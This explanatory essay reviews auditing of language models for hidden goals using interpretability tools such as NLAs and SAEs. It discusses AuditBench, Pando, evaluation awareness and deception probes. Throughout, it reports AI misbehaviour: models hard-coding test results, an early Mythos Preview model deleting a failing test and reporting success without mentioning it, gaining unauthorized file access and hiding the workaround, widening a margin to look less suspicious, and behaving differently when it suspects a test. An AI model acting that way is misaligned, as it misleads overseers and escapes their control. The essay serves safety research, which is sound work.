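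Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without searching any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the activations along the reply. Some descriptions, most often those at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, described the behaviour as a case of known reward-model bias. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

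The value of the NLA depended on what else the agent could use:

- With all the training data available to search, the NLA still raised the success rate.
- With only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, the NLA did not help. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once.
- Agents did better with only the pretraining data than with all of it. When they had the later fine-tuning data too, they assumed that the problem started there and mostly searched in the wrong place.

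The NLA mainly helped agents see what the behaviours had in common, which is arguably harder and more valuable than finding individual behaviours. It didn't help them find many more of those.

The first of two reasons to be careful with this result is the choice of layer. The researchers read activations from just before the midpoint of the model because Lindsey and colleagues had already found the reward-model feature there. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model, a depth the team often uses elsewhere, produced text about specific biases but never about reward models. An auditor who had used that depth would have found the biases but missed their cause, and would have had no known answer to show that another layer was better. Training several NLAs at different depths would reduce this risk but multiply the compute needed.

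The other doubt is whether the description's link to reward models came from the activation. The verbaliser, the half of the NLA that writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained the false Oxford study. It might detect a chocolate recipe in the activation and add the link to reward models from its own stored information. The difference between layers counts against this explanation, since a verbaliser with the same stored information should have added the link at the later layer too. Either way, the auditor learns that the model contains information about the biases. But only an intervention, like the one on the SAE features, would show that this information influenced the model when it wrote the recipe.

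### Fourteen behaviours instead of one

A tool that does well on one model might not be useful on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, most of which are closer to habits than to goals. Some were conspicuous, such as flattering every user. Others appeared only in certain contexts, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

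The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, either by showing it good, unrevealing answers or by using KTO, which also penalised revealing answers and worked better. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two choices at each step gave 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model normally, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. Some tools were white-box (they read or change a model's internals) and others were black-box (they use only its inputs and outputs). The agent ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

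| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with varied openings written by another model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with varied openings | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

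The three best tools are all black-box. Without another model to write varied inputs, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone, at about 35%.

SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. One exception was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, where it used features for AI governance and criticism of government to decide what to ask about. But it succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

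The way the researchers used the SAE may partly explain its poor results. They took a ready-made one for Llama 3.3 70B, so its dictionary might not have contained features for what the fine-tuning had added. They ran it on 50 generic prompts, which might not have activated a behaviour that depends on context. They also discarded positions where the active features did not share a recognisable theme, because such positions are probably noise. This filter is sensible for finding flattery, but it could discard evidence of a strategy that combined familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way.

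### From evidence to a correct answer

Several tools produced relevant evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they trace it to three problems.

In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool for making the model continue raw text, it never used the tool. When it could write the start of the model's replies, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

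Other tools distracted the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. When the agent read the red-teaming transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation.

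The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues say that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. Unsupervised methods are supposed to help generate hypotheses, but in this case a correct feature with a correct label did not lead the agent to the right one.

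A more capable agent would presumably do better, and stronger models than Haiku 4.5 were available even then. The SAE's features could be more useful to an agent that asked why they were active. The failure would be more worrying if the goal were unfamiliar, because there would be no obvious way to test the clue.

### What a model says about itself

An auditor helped by a white-box tool might have done just as well by asking the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) account for this by controlling whether and how each model was trained to explain its decisions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled fields, such as the car's colour and horsepower. Each model followed a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A third of the models were trained to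 explain their decisions truthfully, a third were trained to give a false explanation using other fields, and a third had no training in explanation.

For each model, an auditor built from two language models saw ten decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool on the same ten cases. It had to work out the rule and predict the model's decisions on 90 further cases. These are the average accuracies:

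| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own words after "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

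Asking the model for an explanation worked best when its explanation was true, but was worse than using no method when the explanation was false. Without a reliable explanation, gradient-based methods added about three to five percentage points. A gradient measures how much a small change in each field would shift the model's preference between "yes" and "no", and relevance patching refines this idea. SAEs gave no reliable benefit.

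Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but 2% or less of the variation in scores from SAE features. Some of the SAE scores depended much more on which field was being scored than on whether it belonged to the rule. The SAE could show that the model represented a car's colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

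An automated research agent spent about 25 hours trying to improve on these results. After 78 experiments, including some with SAE features and attention weights, its best method was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching.

### A limit on what internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much any white-box tool could help. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Let W be the output of the tool. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

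0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

I is the conditional mutual information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It measures how much information the tool adds about the decision beyond what the auditor could already work out from the other three.

A tool can raise the accuracy of the best guess only by changing the probabilities behind it, and the gain cannot exceed the average change in those probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that change to the square root of half the information the tool supplies, measured in nats. For example, a tool that supplies 0.02 nats can add at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule truthfully and completely, the decision is no longer uncertain, so no tool can add information or improve the guess.

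A tool can also provide information without improving accuracy. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that the answer is "yes", and the tool moves this to either 85% or 95%. The auditor learns something but still guesses "yes" every time. The limit applies only to an ideal predictor, so a real auditor may also gain less because it uses the tool badly, as the agents in AuditBench did.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of audits for rare deception, just as it is of interchange interventions. If a model deceives in one case out of 10,000, even a tool that revealed the trigger perfectly could raise average accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

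### How the planting changes the result

How researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects whether auditors find it. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for models that learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, KTO. On this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat.

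Raw text completion, the best tool overall, succeeded over 80% of the time on models trained with documents. This is unsurprising, since a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will often produce something similar when it continues plain text. White-box tools also helped on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with KTO training, they lowered it by more than three points whichever way the researchers had planted the behaviour.

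*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied this dependence by training three harmless quirks into the small model OLMo-2-1B, using up to seven methods for each. The conclusions about interpretability methods changed strongly and unpredictably with the training method. Wang and colleagues re-examined these models and described two that showed the same quirk about equally often. One was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The other still chatted normally, and the logit lens, which reads an intermediate activation as if it were the model's last one, produced quirk-related words more often for it than for the damaged model.

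Eighty of the Pando models were retrained by a gentler method that compares good and bad answers. The originals had scored only 86% as well as the unmodified Gemma on a test of conversation, and the retrained models recovered much of the loss. The logit lens tended to improve most at recovering a model's rule when that model's general abilities had improved most. In one comparison, an original model gave no reason for its decision, which made the audit less successful. Damage from the original training may therefore partly explain why asking the model helped so little in Pando's no-explanation condition.

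A third set of models shows that no simple rule corrects this. Wang and colleagues had an agent audit 163 medical models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. The agent recovered racial biases best and age biases worst. All three white-box tools helped with race, but steering towards honesty lowered the score for age by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Among models with racial bias, a lens similar to the logit lens recovered more from those that had kept more medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). Among models with gender bias, it recovered less from those that had kept more conversational ability (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they make it risky to rank tools by their results on a single family of planted behaviours.

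### Knowing that there is something to find

Auditors in these tests know a lot that a real auditor would not. In AuditBench, the agent knows that every model has one hidden behaviour, and nine of its ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. In Anthropic's game, the organisers told the teams about one of the behaviours.

This matters most for false alarms. Suppose an audit flags half of the models that have a hidden goal and one in ten of those that don't. Every alarm is correct if all the models in the test have a hidden goal, but about 95% of alarms are false if only one model in a hundred has one. A test needs some models without a hidden goal to measure the false alarm rate.

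In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models and correctly identified the three that had been sabotaging Anthropic's work, without flagging the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, though someone picking three of the five at random would be right one time in ten. The saboteurs had also not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

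Knowing the form of the answer in advance also helps, and in one test it helped about as much as access to a model's internals. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that generates decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten observed decisions, and takes a vote among them. The program had no access to the models' internals, but it was built on the correct assumption that the hidden rule was a decision tree. It was right 77.1% of the time for models without explanations and 78.5% for those with false ones, about as often as the auditor with gradients.

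The blind audits test one kind of discovery, since three of Anthropic's teams found the planted objective, reward-model sycophancy, without being told to think about reward models. But this sycophancy was a familiar type of problem that they had not yet thought to check for in this model. The researchers had also taught it to the model through documents that described it, so an NLA or a search engine could find a ready-made phrase for it. A goal that emerged from ordinary training might have no such phrase, either in the data or in the model's memory.

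Of these tests, Pando's more complicated rules come closest to a variable with no name. Each is a random combination of conditions on four fields, a concept no one would think of, although the auditor does have the list of fields. With no explanation from the model, the auditor predicted 60.8% of decisions for such rules using relevance patching, compared with 57.2% without a tool. For some of these rules, always giving the more common answer would have been right up to 60% of the time. Relevance patching did help the auditor name the right fields, raising the auditor's score from 34% to 57% on a scale that penalises both missing fields and wrong ones. But the auditor still could not work out how the model combined them.

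## Discoveries in ordinary models, including signs of deception

Developers also use these methods on models in which nobody has planted anything. Findings then need an independent check, because there is no known answer to compare them with. If researchers look inside a model because it did something odd, the method helps explain a problem they already knew about. To reveal a goal that nobody had thought to look for, the method would have to produce the first evidence of it.

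Most of the public cases come from Anthropic, which publishes a long report, called a system card, with each major model.

### Tracing odd behaviour to a cause

Researchers noticed early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answering English prompts in Russian and other languages before they looked for a cause inside the model. In one example from Anthropic's system card, a distressed user is drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother sleeps in the next room. An SAE feature for Russia was already active at the word "next", before the user mentioned vodka, so the vodka alone probably doesn't explain the Russian reply. An early NLA also described the message as probably translated from Russian.

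When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They also looked at five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In each, the right language appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared.

The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to guess a user's native language from slight cues. The researchers later found examples like this in the training data. This is a good check because the existence of the faulty examples doesn't depend on the NLA being reliable. Retraining the model without them would be a stronger check.

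Behaviour also prompted the search inside Opus 4.6, after automated tests showed that the model sometimes misreported what a software tool returned. In one test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Features for deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive.

The researchers computed an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output. It showed that the model had computed the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. An "ends in 91" feature from that calculation then outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The deception features became active only after the model gave its answer. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced doubts such as "hold on, are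 you sure the output is 491?" The model therefore seems to have detected the discrepancy after creating it. The report was still false, but there is no sign of a plan to deceive.

In a third case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48. Training had rewarded 48 by mistake, and the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer. An attribution graph confirmed this by tracing the error to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem.

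Anthropic compared SAE features at several stages of Opus 4.6's training, without starting from a particular behaviour, and inspected those that had changed most. Many of the changes matched the aims of the training, such as more attention to factual accuracy in tests of honesty. But the activation of a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content also rose across many kinds of test, even though Opus 4.6 made fewer unprompted spiritual remarks than its predecessor in behavioural tests. Nobody has shown what this rise means or whether it matters.

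### Graders and cover-ups

Anthropic monitored SAE features at scale while training Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers chose features for a list of concepts, including deception, cheating on tasks and distress, and added features that had stood out in earlier investigations. They flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Researchers read the most worrying of the rest.

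Monitoring a model's internal features uncovered episodes that nobody had pointed to. In one, found through a "strategic manipulation" feature, the model searched a computer's files for the criteria used to grade its work, and eventually found them. In another, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active as it did so. People had chosen most of the concepts being monitored, so this kind of search can find new instances of a familiar problem more easily than an unfamiliar problem.

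In two training transcripts, the NLA also suggested a motive that the model never wrote down. In the first, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used them anyway and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. NLA descriptions referred to this as a "compliance marker" and a trick, and included speculation about what the grader would check.

In the second, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The instructions mentioned a reward for passing the tests, but the model wrote nothing about grading. NLA descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens.

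Anyone reading these transcripts could see the broken rules, but only the NLA pointed to reasoning about a grader. The SAE showed an active feature for knowingly breaking rules during the deletion, but none for graders. Anthropic suspects that the SAE's dictionary was too small to include one. The NLA's mention of a grader may also have been a guess, since a person who saw a variable called "No_macro_used" might well think of a grader too. Anthropic did not test whether the unspoken reasoning affected what the model did.

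The closest thing to a causal test is the earlier experiment that edited "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations. But the model's preference for even numbers in that experiment was fragile. It depended on the size of the promised reward, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

Early versions of Mythos Preview also covered up misconduct in rare cases. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, found a workaround that gave it unauthorized access, and set the workaround to remove itself afterwards. The model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which is plausible, but features for manipulation and concealment were active, and the NLA described the cleanup as a way to avoid detection.

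In the other, the model accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up. It submitted that number and widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which supports the view that it found the answer by accident.

The researchers seem to have started from the behaviour in both cases. The second case depends little on interpretability because the model wrote down its reasons for adjusting the margin, but the first depends on it more because the visible explanation was innocent. Two methods contradicted that explanation, though they are not fully independent because both use the same model's activations. Anthropic has not seen such cover-ups in the final version.

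Later models show similar signs. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader even though the prompt did not mention grading. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Anthropic says this reasoning appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour but is worth watching. In Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again found significant rates of reasoning about grading, some of it unspoken.

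In work reported in the Mythos Preview card, researchers used steering to investigate what led the model to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Unexpectedly, amplifying directions for peaceful or relaxed emotions made these actions more common, while amplifying frustration or paranoia made them less common. Positive emotions seemed to make the model less likely to stop and think. Without steering, positive emotion directions were also more active, on average, before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. The emotion directions came from labelled stories, so researchers can discover an unexpected cause with a supervised method if they test enough candidates.

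### Does the model suspect a test?

A model may behave better than it would in ordinary use when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic compared features at different stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training and found a large increase in evaluation awareness on tests of alignment. According to Nanda, the model's score of 0% for misalignment had looked too good, and the feature comparison helped to explain it by suggesting that the model realised these were tests.

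Nanda credits the remedy to a much simpler method. Researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and took the difference. Subtracting this difference from the model's activations seemed to stop it from treating the scenarios as tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure Opus 4.6's unstated awareness of being tested. They took 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript and had a judge model check each token's NLA description for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions contained such a reference. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%.

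The measured rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

A 5% threshold is low for a rule of this kind. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, a transcript with 50 descriptions would be flagged about 5% of the time. Two flags in 50 transcripts are also consistent with a background rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Rates just above the threshold are weak evidence by themselves. The case for the method depends mainly on whether its measurements change as expected.

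The researchers tested this with three manipulations:

- They compared evaluations with ordinary use. The NLA mentioned tests more often on evaluations.
- They steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. On all six evaluations in the main test, the measured rate rose or fell as predicted.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. A chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

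Each has a weakness. The steering added a direction for "being tested" to every layer, including the one that the NLA reads, so the NLA may just have described what the researchers added. The other two avoid this problem but change the text, and a model can recognise that a question has the format of a benchmark without believing that anyone is testing it. Together, the three make it likely that the NLA responds to something related to evaluation awareness, but they do not show how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

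The measure can also miss obvious cases. On a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA indicated awareness less often than the model expressed it. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to the model's stated suspicion did not mention that suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Anthropic applied the NLA to Mythos Preview just before each reply in its automated behavioural tests. It found evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of turns and ambiguous signs of it in another 9.4%. In ordinary coding work, about 0.3% of turns showed evaluation awareness. A supervised direction for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the NLA, so at least one of them was often wrong.

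Suppressing evaluation awareness can show whether it affects behaviour. In Opus 4.6, suppressing one of four directions linked to this awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. Suppressing the others had much less effect. In a blackmail test, the model still almost never chose blackmail. Suppression there nearly eliminated explicit statements that it was being tested, but unstated awareness remained fairly common. Anthropic also notes that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing this would make the model more compliant even with real users.

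The NLA was useful because it revealed evaluation awareness in transcripts where the text gave no sign of it, but in most of these experiments researchers were already looking for evaluation awareness.

### Predicting what would change a behaviour

These cases are a small selection, and several stand out because the methods seemed to work. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three kinds of tool on a much larger set of natural behaviours. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour and varies the prompt to find what causes it.

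In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function adds min to a random whole number below max, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. The input names caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 replies when CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b".

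CHIVE collects 30 replies to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out surprising behaviours, then edits each prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge model checks whether the experiments support the explanation.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded those in between. The false claims are plausible because Opus had selected them for testing.

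A second model, the predictor, read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The scores below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
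|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

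The main reason seems to be that the tools show what is present but not what causes what. NLA descriptions almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that an edit would change. But among 479 claims where the edit did affect the behaviour, they explicitly stated the causal link for only three (0.6%). Reading the descriptions for every token, instead of just the tokens the predictor chose, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

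Some NLA descriptions were misleading. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but the change stopped Gemma from looking up "xqc".

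Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the test is only a proxy, since anyone who can edit the prompt could run the experiment instead of predicting its result. They did not let the predictor intervene on activations, because that would come close to running the experiment. This excludes the kind of check that made several of the Claude findings convincing. The test also leaves out behaviours that occur less than 30% of the time and covers only causes found in the prompt. The cause of the Russian replies was in the training data, so no edit to the prompt could have revealed it directly.

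The result also differs from the results of audits in which NLAs helped find planted objectives. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they often show up as concepts unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. A hidden goal that arose naturally might resemble either case, and would be easier to notice if the model represented it during unrelated tasks.

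Karvonen and colleagues also examined whether these tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which people then test in other ways. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours from the NLA study, including the Russian replies and the misreported tool result, but not the causes. They asked each model for five possible explanations of each behaviour. For every behaviour, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers may therefore have learned little from the NLA that they could not have guessed.

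I find this persuasive for those four cases, although the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and could have unintentionally emphasised the relevant details. The experiment also starts from a behaviour someone has noticed. A model with a hidden goal may not have done anything odd yet, so an auditor would have nothing to describe. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools could still be useful for scanning many transcripts, which is closer to what such an auditor needs.

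### Signs of deception

An auditor looking for deception could monitor SAE features labelled "deception" or train a supervised probe on examples of honest and deceptive answers. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested the first approach. It put 38 models in a game where lying helped them win, and found lying in every model family. In the models whose SAE features the researchers examined, features automatically labelled as related to deception were rarely active during the lies. Steering with more than 100 such features did not prevent the lying.

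The study had more success without the feature labels. In a separate insider-trading scenario, patterns across many unlabelled features separated deceptive responses from compliant ones, which suggests that the activations contained relevant information that the labels did not capture. But seeing this separation still required knowing which responses were deceptive. A supervised probe needs the same knowledge, and probes usually do better than SAEs once the concept is known. Both methods could also pick up differences in wording or topic. Unlabelled features are therefore a way to look for new kinds of deception, but these results do not show that they can identify one without responses already labelled as deceptive or compliant.

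A deception feature, active or not, is thus poor evidence of whether a model is being honest. An active one may simply reflect the content of the user's request. Opus 4.6 once refused to help make safety tests harder for models to recognise, giving the odd reason that this would undermine the tests. The researchers wondered whether this was a false excuse. Features for deception and harm were active, but they had become active while the model read the request, and no new ones appeared when it gave its reasons. The model seems to have sincerely mistaken a legitimate request for a harmful one.

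In the case of the misreported tool result, the concept described something the model had already done. The concept can also be active during an action that the model treats as acceptable. When a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from putting a risky setting in a script, the model left a place for the user to add it later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, but NLA descriptions suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate.

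A feature for wrongdoing can help prevent it. In one episode, Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials that nobody had given it. The model tended to stop and refuse when researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe code, but when they suppressed the feature, it carried on by ordinary means without considering the search. The feature apparently represented both the risky action and the idea that it was wrong. An auditor who treated the feature's activity as a measure of bad intent would have misread the model when it was about to refuse.

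Timing and interventions can distinguish between some of these possibilities. If a model intends to deceive, a representation of the intended false belief should be active before the model writes the statement, and changing that representation should change what it writes. As with any goal, the model should also try another way of creating the belief if the first fails, and it should have no reason to lie if the truth would serve its purpose equally well. None of the published Claude cases includes all of these tests.
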